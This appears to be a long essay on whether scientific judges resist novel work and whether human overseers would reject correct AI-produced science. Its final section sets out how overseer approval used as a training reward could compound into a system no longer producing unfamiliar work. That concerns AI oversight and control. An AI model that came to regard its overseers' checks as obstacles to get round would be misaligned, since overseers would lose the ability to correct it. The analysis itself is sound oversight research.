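They measured a paper's novelty by the journals it cites. For each pair of journals in the reference list, they compared how many papers that year cited both with how many would if citations were shuffled at random. If 40 papers cite both journals, and shuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the pair scores (40 − 100) ÷ 15 = −4, which makes it an unusual combination. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are very unusual, and as conventional if its typical pair is very common. A paper can be both if it cites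 a familiar literature along with a few sources rarely combined with it.

Journals accepted 32 per cent of the submissions overall. With other features held constant, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. The gap between the most and least conventional fifths was much larger, at 19.9 points in favour of the most conventional. Papers that were both novel and conventional generally did best. This fits Friedman's account of how Einstein led physicists to general relativity from things they already believed, though a reference list is only a rough sign of whether an author has connected new ideas to accepted ones in this way.

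Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Across the journals with usable reviews, reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty, although reviewers for the physical science journals favored novel papers somewhat. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel fifth of papers 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. *Cell*'s editors were also unusual in being less likely to send very conventional papers out for review.

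Missing papers are the main weakness of this study. The researchers could calculate novelty only for papers that were eventually published, because they took reference lists from the published versions. They could not trace 46 per cent of the papers that *Cell* rejected, and they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions to the physical science journals. Waterston's paper on gases would have been missing from data like these for 45 years. If the missing papers were more novel than the rest, the study underestimates how much journals penalise novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked their results on 2,778 papers for which they had the original submission to *Cell*, and again found that more novel papers were more likely to be accepted. But all of those papers had been published too, so the check cannot rule out this bias.

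### Why funders and journals might differ

Both groups may be unbiased. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, in which scientists value work that changes what they believe. Suppose reviewers give a surprising hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true and a familiar one a 90 per cent chance. By Bayes's rule, a result that is 50 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise the surprising hypothesis from 10 to 85 per cent, but the familiar one only from 90 to 99.8 per cent. A journal editor who wants results that change minds will therefore prefer the surprising paper. A funder has to decide before there is a result, when the surprising hypothesis still seems 90 per cent likely to be false.

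That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of topics that had never occurred together, while Teplitskiy and colleagues counted pairs of journals that were merely rare. A paper could easily be among the most novel by one measure and ordinary by the other. To test whether having results explains the difference, researchers would have to apply the same measure to a set of proposals and the papers that came out of them.

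### What happens after publication

Acceptance by a journal doesn't mean that other scientists will use the work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for papers that cited journals no earlier paper had cited together, and scored a paper as more novel when those combinations were harder to make. They followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001, across every discipline in the Web of Science database.

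Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited at first, but more likely to be among them in the long run. The novel papers' citation counts also varied more, which made novel work riskier. A university that judged researchers by citations over the first few years would have undervalued many of the best novel papers. Novel papers also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

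That last finding appears to contradict the records from the 49 journals. It could mean that leading journals reject novel papers, but authors might also send such papers elsewhere because they expect a rejection, or because a specialist journal suits them better. Data on published papers alone can't distinguish these possibilities. They also can't rule out that novel papers did well in the long run because journals had accepted only the best of them.

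Delay can also have innocent explanations. Scientists may cite an unusual paper late because they spent years testing it, as careful scientists should. The cause of delay is also unclear in Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), which finds that, among about 700,000 publications, journals took longer to handle the more novel ones. Reviewers may have resisted those papers, or editors may have had trouble finding qualified reviewers.

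### Rejected papers that became famous

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rest later appeared elsewhere. On average the accepted papers collected more citations, and papers that reviewers liked did better than those they disliked. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014).

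This result suggests that editors were poor at spotting the biggest successes, but the numbers are too small to show that editors were prejudiced against them. The three journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that reached print, or about one in thirteen. If editors had drawn those 62 at random, the chance that none of the top 14 was among them would have been about one in three. Editors also rejected 722 of all the manuscripts without review, according to Physics Today, and at that rate they would have rejected about 10 of any 14 papers without review.

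Siler wondered whether the editors were afraid of unconventional research. But the study didn't measure how conventional the papers were, and a paper can be cited thousands of times just for describing a useful method. Bloom (2014), writing as executive editor of the *BMJ*, replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that editors and reviewers do different jobs. Reviewers assess whether the work was done properly and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Editors mostly choose what will interest their readers, and the *BMJ* does not try to predict citations. An editor can reject a sound laboratory study because the journal's readers are practising doctors, without misjudging the science.

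The distinction is good, but it doesn't make editors' choices reliable. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) describes research in which several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions. They agreed only modestly, and they disagreed because criteria such as novelty and likely interest were loosely defined. Two people can at least check correctness against the same evidence.

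Other comparisons reflect better on journals. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected papers with the typical paper in whichever journal eventually published them, and found that the rejected papers received only about 40 per cent as many citations on average. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* examined the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, where published articles averaged 34.4 citations, while rejected manuscripts later published in other journals averaged 13.7. The journal still turned down quite a few papers that did well elsewhere. Of the rejected manuscripts that other journals published, 57 per cent appeared in one with a higher impact factor, and 38 per cent of those received more citations than the average article in the journal that had rejected them.

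### Whether AI reviewers penalise unfamiliar work

Researchers have begun to study how language models judge novelty when reviewing papers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, compared comments by OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of human reviewers. On papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, GPT-4 was roughly a tenth as likely as the humans to comment on novelty. Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Blind Spots*, found that criticisms by several models focused on technical validity and addressed novelty much less than those of human experts did.

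A model that overlooks novelty when reviewing a paper does not necessarily penalize it. An unconventional author might even benefit, if the model checks the argument and ignores how odd it looks. The danger is that a model marks a claim as wrong because it is unfamiliar, and neither study tested for that. Researchers could take papers known to be correct, restate them in unfamiliar vocabulary without changing the argument, and check whether the model's scores fall. The models in both studies are also far behind those of late 2026, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of current systems.

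### Do opponents have to die?

Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents die implies that older scientists should be slower to accept new theories. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, tested this on the reception of Darwin's theory. They studied 67 British scientists who were adults when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859 and who lived for at least another ten years. By 1869 about three quarters of them accepted that species evolve. Those who still refused were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Among those who changed their minds, older scientists did so as quickly as younger ones.

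The acceptance of continental drift supports Planck's claim even less. In *Acceptance of Plate Tectonic Theory by Geologists*, Matthew Nitecki and colleagues (1978) reported a survey of American geologists taken about a decade after the *Eltanin* record. A large majority accepted plate tectonics, though some still thought it unproven. If a geologist's career lasts 40 years, only about a quarter of the profession retires in a decade, so retirements and deaths cannot account for most of the change. Many geologists must have changed their minds. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, the sociologist Peter Messeri (1988) found that older earth scientists had adopted the theory sooner than younger ones. One likely reason is that a scientist with a secure reputation risks less by backing a doubtful idea.

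A famous scientist might hold back a field without being stubborn. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while active in research. They compared the small subfields in which each had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited.

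Because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of a subfield, this is fairly good evidence that the scientist's presence had kept outsiders away. The pattern also held for sudden deaths alone. Hardly any of the 452 scientists could have blocked newcomers directly. In their last five years, three had sat on panels that award government grants and three had edited journals. The effect was largest for the most eminent scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Collaborators who controlled money or access to journals may have kept newcomers out even after the death, but the evidence for this is less certain.

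The paper's title suggests more support for Planck than its results give. Planck was talking about people who reject a new truth, but the newcomers mostly applied more recent ideas to the subfield's usual questions and did not overturn its existing beliefs. They also did not publish more in total, since they wrote fewer papers elsewhere. The effect came mainly from scientists who died relatively young, whereas Planck's remark implies it should come from the oldest. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish their own subject, which they describe as normal science, from resistance to new paradigms. They note that tests of whether established scientists resist new paradigms have found little evidence that they do.

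Studies that look for bias only in editorial decisions miss the papers that outsiders never write. If potential authors expect hostility, a journal can treat every submission fairly and still publish less unconventional work than its editors would like.

### Unusual combinations and changed standards

The statistical measures of novelty would miss some of the changes that interested Kuhn most. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity cited no other papers, so it contains no pairs of journals to score. Subject headings have a different problem, because they come from a vocabulary that predates the work. A librarian who indexed Copernicus's book with the headings of his day would have chosen "earth", "sun", "planets" and "motion", as for any other astronomy book. A count of those headings would not show that Copernicus had changed which bodies counted as planets.

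Conversely, a paper that applies a standard statistical method to a disease for the first time may score as highly novel, even though nobody has to change their idea of a good explanation to accept it. Judges who welcome such a paper could still reject a theory that drops a problem they consider essential.

Citations have a related weakness as a measure of whether judges were right. Later scientists cite what they find useful, and they usually work within the same paradigm as the judges. Someone counting citations in American geology in 1940 would have concluded that the critics of continental drift had judged well.

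Two older experiments are closer to Kuhn's subject because they varied whether the work agreed with what the judges believed. The psychologist Michael Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with identical methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods lower when the results contradicted their own theoretical position. Jonathan Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, gave studies of extrasensory perception to parapsychologists and sceptics. Both groups rated studies that agreed with them more highly, and the effect was stronger among the sceptics.

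Some of this is reasonable. When a new experiment conflicts with a well-supported belief, a fault in the experiment is often the more likely explanation, and the sceptics had good grounds for their belief. But Mahoney's reviewers were rating methods they could read for themselves, so the results should have affected their ratings much less. A journal could reduce the problem by having reviewers assess the methods before they see the results.

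That remedy works because Mahoney's reviewers already roughly agreed on what a good experiment is. It would not have satisfied Newton's critics on the Continent, who could confirm his predictions and still object that he had not explained what causes gravity.

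## Human judges and scientific results produced by AI

Unlike Newton and his critics, players of the board game Go agree about what counts as success. They place stones on a grid to surround territory, and the player with more territory wins. If experts misjudge a machine's move, they may find out within hours.

### Move 37 and what a win can prove

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, whom Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) calls the best player of the past decade. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals usually avoided such moves early in a game, because the opponent can reply along the fourth line and secure too much territory at the side.

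Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who commentated in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had surprised him. According to the Future of Life Institute, many commentators suspected that some of AlphaGo's moves in that game were errors, but the moves later gave it an advantage.

AlphaGo used a network that had learned from human games which moves players tend to make, and it also searched through possible continuations. Redmond said that a programmer had looked up move 37 and found that AlphaGo initially gave it about a one in ten thousand chance of being played. The search then raised the move's ranking because of the positions it led to.

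AlphaGo won. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of it as a mere calculating machine until he saw the move. Three days after the game, the Korean professional Song Taegon said that players had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad.

AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence that move 37 was a good move than the usual story suggests. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game and then fell behind after a few slack moves. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard to say which moves decide a game of Go.

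The fourth game shows how misleading a result can be. Lee won it with move 78, which commentators called brilliant. But *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond went over the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work and that AlphaGo had answered it badly.

By the fifth game, commentators had also become more cautious about calling anything a mistake. AlphaGo made an early move that looked like one, but Google suggested it might have been creative and effective. This caution makes people less likely to dismiss good moves, but it also makes real blunders harder to recognise, and AlphaGo had made a fatal one two days earlier.

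The commentators who doubted move 37 already agreed with AlphaGo's makers about the aim of the game. The move went against a rule of thumb for winning, and such a rule could be corrected by a record of wins.

### Teaching AlphaZero's moves to grandmasters

A win can persuade experts that a strange move was good without helping them recognise the next good one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn to recognise such moves. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

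The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for each position. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same game. They then searched for a pattern *v* that involved few of these numbers and was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the matching step of the worse ones. The condition is *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's numbers for matching positions in the preferred and worse lines.

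Most of the patterns were useless for teaching. The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each pattern and kept only the patterns that helped it play similar positions better. This removed 97.6 per cent of them. The researchers then tested whether the network's numbers for AlphaZero's games accounted for each pattern consistently better than its numbers for games between human grandmasters did. They dropped the 27.1 per cent of the remaining patterns that failed this test. Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

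Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without being given names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
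|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for pieces worth six. Without that weakness, White would have been losing, though the bishop's detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

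The study has no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves, but point out that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then giving everyone the same test.

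If the gains are real, they fit Kuhn's view that people learn a new framework from worked examples, provided the framework overlaps with what they already know. AlphaZero's chess does overlap with ours. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network.

The overlap may be smaller where a program does its most advanced work. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another program that plays at grandmaster level. They identified human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of its network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers.

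A player can also understand a move without valuing it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, describes grandmasters who named AlphaZero's move as a possibility but chose another. They understood the language of chess, but they gave more weight to principles such as keeping the king safe and not losing pieces. Players can test those priorities by playing on, but scientists often cannot test theirs.

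### When the experts had the wrong answers

Physicists made a simpler kind of mistake in October 2026. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists and gave them to AI agents, which are language models with tools such as web search and programming. In one problem, the agent had to take a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime and redo it in four dimensions. One of the physicists who did the original calculation had needed about a day.

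The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, all of those answers were right.

In these cases, some of the people best qualified to judge the work rejected correct answers, but the rejections had nothing to do with paradigms. The specialists accepted the agent's answers once they found their own mistakes, and they used the same physics throughout. Such errors are still hard to eliminate because a grader usually looks again only when the answers disagree, so an agent that made the same mistake as the specialist would have received full marks.

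Two other questions raised an issue similar to Kuhn's point about words. After the runs, the researchers found that these questions did not fully specify their conventions, so agents could read them differently and reach different correct answers. They widened the answer key to accept those answers.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra still missed one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues admit that the intended solution involved some play on the terms in the question, but they kept the problem because researchers often have to make sense of imprecise data.

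The problems were what the researchers call "turn-the-crank" research, in which physicists extend a known result with known techniques. This is normal science in Kuhn's sense. Such problems also suited the grading method, which compared only final numbers, so specialists could mark an answer without following the agent's reasoning. They could not grade a new theory this way if its main claim was that physicists had been calculating the wrong quantity.

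### Research papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked them to write their own papers on those questions, a task with no answer key. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing power for experiments.

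The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. Kirgis and colleagues used these reviewers because ordinary conference reviewing is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

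Reviewer David Africa found the choice of experiments bizarre, thought the agent had picked the personality traits by hand, and found the writing so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. Reviewer Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which he called "proof by example".

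These reviewers might have been defending their own way of doing research. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions using their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

But the agents' starting ideas were familiar to the reviewers, who said that they resembled their own early approaches. The agents had also used a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting either paper and made many of the same criticisms. For example, it noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing else would work. Both papers were poor, so this agreement does not show whether the AI reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. One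 outside reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Conferences often prefer papers that show something works, and both agents reported mainly that things did not. Even a reader who welcomes negative results should reject a general conclusion drawn from a few small tests. The rejections therefore look correct, and the reasons for them would be familiar to any experimental scientist. A second run on the question about tables, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults. The reviewers also praised the literature reviews and the technical work, and they found a few minor results interesting.

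### Ideas that lost their appeal in practice

Experts can also be too generous to unfamiliar ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote or reviewed research ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know whether a person or a language model had produced each idea, judged the AI's ideas to be more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

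The same group then tested some of the ideas by having researchers carry them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within their preferred topics. Humans had produced 19 of the ideas and AI had produced 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

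| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further on every measure and ended up below those for the human ideas, although with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

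Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, they could see that some methods hardly beat simple alternatives, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had overlooked. Part of the fall occurred because six of the AI proposals had included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic tests. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

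This is closer to false acceptance than to the resistance Kuhn described. It also contrasts with the medical grant competition, in which judges marked down the most novel proposals, though the two studies measured novelty differently. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is better evidence about the judges than about what AI can now propose. For both kinds of idea, the scores before and after were mostly only weakly related, so the first reviews were a poor guide to which projects would succeed.

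### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

In mathematics, a program can take over part of the judging. Chandra and colleagues note that by October 2026 AI agents had solved several important open problems. These included the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize, and a well-known conjecture about percolation, the study of how connections spread through a random network. Both solutions have formal proofs, and the percolation proof is in Lean.

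The percolation theorem is about an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with probability *p*. If *p* is small, the open links form only finite clusters. Above some critical value *p*<sub>c</sub>, there is an infinite cluster. According to the theorem, there is no infinite cluster exactly at *p*<sub>c</sub> in any grid of two or more dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved this for two dimensions and for eleven or more, but not for three.

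Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning to know that the argument is valid, which mathematicians still cannot say of Mochizuki's argument. But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water, and the AI proof establishes that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. If someone had written the formal statement as "some smooth flow reaches infinite speed" and forgotten to require finite energy, an easy example would prove it. A flow with velocity (*x*, *y*, −2*z*)/(1 − *t*) at the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) satisfies the equations with a suitable pressure, and its speed becomes infinite at time *t* = 1.

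That example does not answer the prize problem, because the fluid moves arbitrarily fast far from the centre and so has infinite energy from the start. The official problem excludes it by requiring the initial velocity to fade quickly with distance. Lean would still accept a correct proof of the careless statement, so a mathematician has to compare the formal statement with the official one, which is far less work than checking the proof.

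Known cases help with this comparison. On a one-dimensional grid, a single closed link cuts the line, so an infinite cluster exists only if *p* = 1, and then every point belongs to it. The percolation theorem is therefore false in one dimension. If the formal definitions gave a different result, they would contain an error.

Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show whether it contains new ideas or whether they matter. Mathematicians cared about this long before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over their proof came from a desire for people to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. The same desire explains some of the work mathematicians have done in response to AI proofs. After an AI disproved the unit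 distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians published remarks on the result.

The AI proofs answer questions that mathematicians had already asked, in terms they already used. A proof may introduce new concepts, but in Lean each one needs an explicit definition that leads back to the foundations of mathematics, so a word cannot change its meaning unnoticed the way "planet" did for readers of Copernicus. Mathematicians might find the new concepts ugly or pointless, perhaps wrongly, but they could not reasonably reject the theorem for that reason.

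### Whether AI has tested incommensurability yet

A real test would require an AI system to produce correct work that competent judges reject because of their concepts or their standards for a good answer. It would also require later evidence that the judges were wrong. No AI result described here meets these conditions. The grandmasters came closest, since they passed over good moves that broke their principles, but they and AlphaZero had the same goal of winning at chess.

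Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, treats as an open question whether AI amounts to a paradigm shift in how science is organised. Such a shift need not change how results are judged, because scientists could delegate most of their work to machines and still apply their current standards. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzles to Paradigms*, come closer to Kuhn's subject. They distinguish AI systems that solve puzzles by accepted methods from those that explore alternative concepts, and warn that in exploratory work the criteria for checking a result may themselves be unstable. According to Chandra and colleagues, autonomous agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics as of October 2026, so physicists had no new theory from an AI to judge.

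The most Kuhnian disagreement so far is about which problems deserve attention. Chandra and colleagues observe that when physicists ask agents for new problems, the agents concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. They call this a difference in "taste", and say that the observation comes from their own experience and that they cannot quantify it. The physicists may well be right, since a problem can be new and still lead nowhere. But Kuhn thought that a paradigm teaches scientists which problems matter, so the physicists' lack of interest is not independent evidence that a problem is unimportant. Researchers could test the physicists' judgment the way Si and colleagues tested research ideas, by randomly assigning people to work on problems that physicists had either dismissed or liked, and comparing the results.

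## Whether overseers would reject correct superhuman science

When physicists find an AI system's research questions dull, they can ignore them at little cost. An overseer's verdict matters more, because it can change what the system does next. The worry about overseers rests on four premises:

1. Superhuman science will use concepts that people do not yet have.
2. Overseers will judge it by their present standards.
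3. Those standards will lead them to reject correct work.
4. Their verdicts will shape what AI systems produce.

If all four are true, overseers will turn down some of the best work and also train AI systems to stop producing it.

### Whether superhuman science needs new concepts

An AI system could surpass the best human scientists only by calculating faster and making fewer mistakes. Most AI results so far answer existing questions in existing terms. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that writes machine learning papers, and reports that the system works well within "the existing scientific playbook" but shows no sign of creating a new one. This is weak evidence about later systems because AI is improving quickly.

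New concepts also differ in how hard they are to learn. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once stated, and distinctions that match no human concept. The Copernican "planet" was an idea of the first kind. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "alien concepts" for those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, even with effort and good explanations.

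Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to claim that many such concepts could exist. If any set of a network's internal states counts as a property, a network with only 300 possible states has 2³⁰⁰ properties, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. People could never describe more than a tiny fraction of them. But almost all of these properties are arbitrary groupings that no network would use, so the count does not show that AI systems have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is a question for experiments, but add that researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside AI systems partly because those were the concepts they looked for.

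Overseers can sometimes check a result without understanding the concepts behind it. If an AI system designs a drug using distinctions that nobody can put into words, doctors can still test whether patients recover. New concepts make checking hardest when the result is itself a theory, or an argument that something is safe.

### Whether present standards would fail

Overseers will start by judging the work by their present standards because they have no others. Mathematicians faced this situation in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code that no human has read through. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the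 organisations behind Lean and its main library announced full confidence in it the next day.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Mathematicians learned this standard from human proofs. It is a reasonable standard for deciding whether mathematicians have finished their work, but failing it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. An overseer who gave one overall verdict could easily confuse whether the work is finished with whether the theorem is true.

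Standards can also change quickly. McBurnett quotes a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao urged colleagues to care less about who proves a result first and more about explaining, refereeing and improving proofs. Overseers may therefore revise their standards as they gain experience, much as Laudan thought scientists do.

It is harder to show that present standards would lead overseers to reject correct work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas. Their example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. But those physicists had a good reason to believe in it, since every other wave they knew of needed a medium. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) holds that neither citation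 measures nor peer reviewers reliably identify the research that will start a field's next cycle. But a reviewer can fail to foresee a paper's importance while agreeing that every claim in it is true.

The history of continental drift supports the premise better, because geologists did reject a largely correct claim for reasons of method. The same caution often gives the right answer, as it did with cold fusion. Overseers will probably reject some correct work that uses new concepts, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

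### What verdicts do to later work

The fourth premise is the most secure, at least where developers train an AI system using its overseers' approval as a reward. Wegener could keep publishing after geologists rejected his theory, but each rejection makes an AI system trained this way less likely to produce similar work.

Suppose a system's papers are equally often right whether they use old or new concepts, but overseers approve 60 per cent of the papers that use old concepts and 30 per cent of those that use new ones. If each round of training scales the number of each kind in proportion to its approval rate, the ratio of new-concept papers to old-concept papers halves every round. New-concept papers would fall from half of the system's output to about 3 per cent after five rounds. Real training is more complicated, but a modest bias can compound into a large effect.

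This does more lasting damage than a single false rejection, because a paper that an AI system has learned not to write can't be recovered later, as Rayleigh recovered Waterston's manuscript from an archive. *The Denario project* (2025), which presents a team of AI research agents, warns of "perpetual normal science", and of a feedback loop if later systems learn from papers that earlier ones wrote.

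Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* calls a similar outcome "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of question. For example, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London in 1849 were highest near the level of the Thames. He blamed bad air that collected in low places, but the cause was contaminated water. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths more accurately without discovering a waterborne germ, which the records did not mention. An overseer who rewarded it for those predictions would have had no reason to object.

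Some evidence suggests that AI is already narrowing research. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which research that used AI covered about 5 per cent less topical ground. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) documents that AI-generated ideas converge, and considers this consistent with a loss of diversity when developers train models on human preferences. Neither finding shows that overseers' rejections caused the narrowing. Djajadikerta attributes it to scientists using AI where data are plentiful.

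Human authors adapt to their judges too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, built a mathematical model in which authors choose between exploring and playing safe by writing whatever reviewers accept, while reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Suppose an author gains 2 units more from exploring than from playing safe when all reviews are careful, and 3 units less when all are superficial. If this difference changes at a steady rate as the share of superficial reviews rises, playing safe is the better choice once that share exceeds 40 per cent. If safe papers also add to reviewers' workload, more reviewers assess superficially, and the field can get stuck with safe papers and superficial reviews.

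The model has a second stable state, in which exploration and careful review support each other. A funder might therefore move a field from the bad state to the good one by paying for careful reviews for a limited time. Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any particular field.

### What happens if overseers relax

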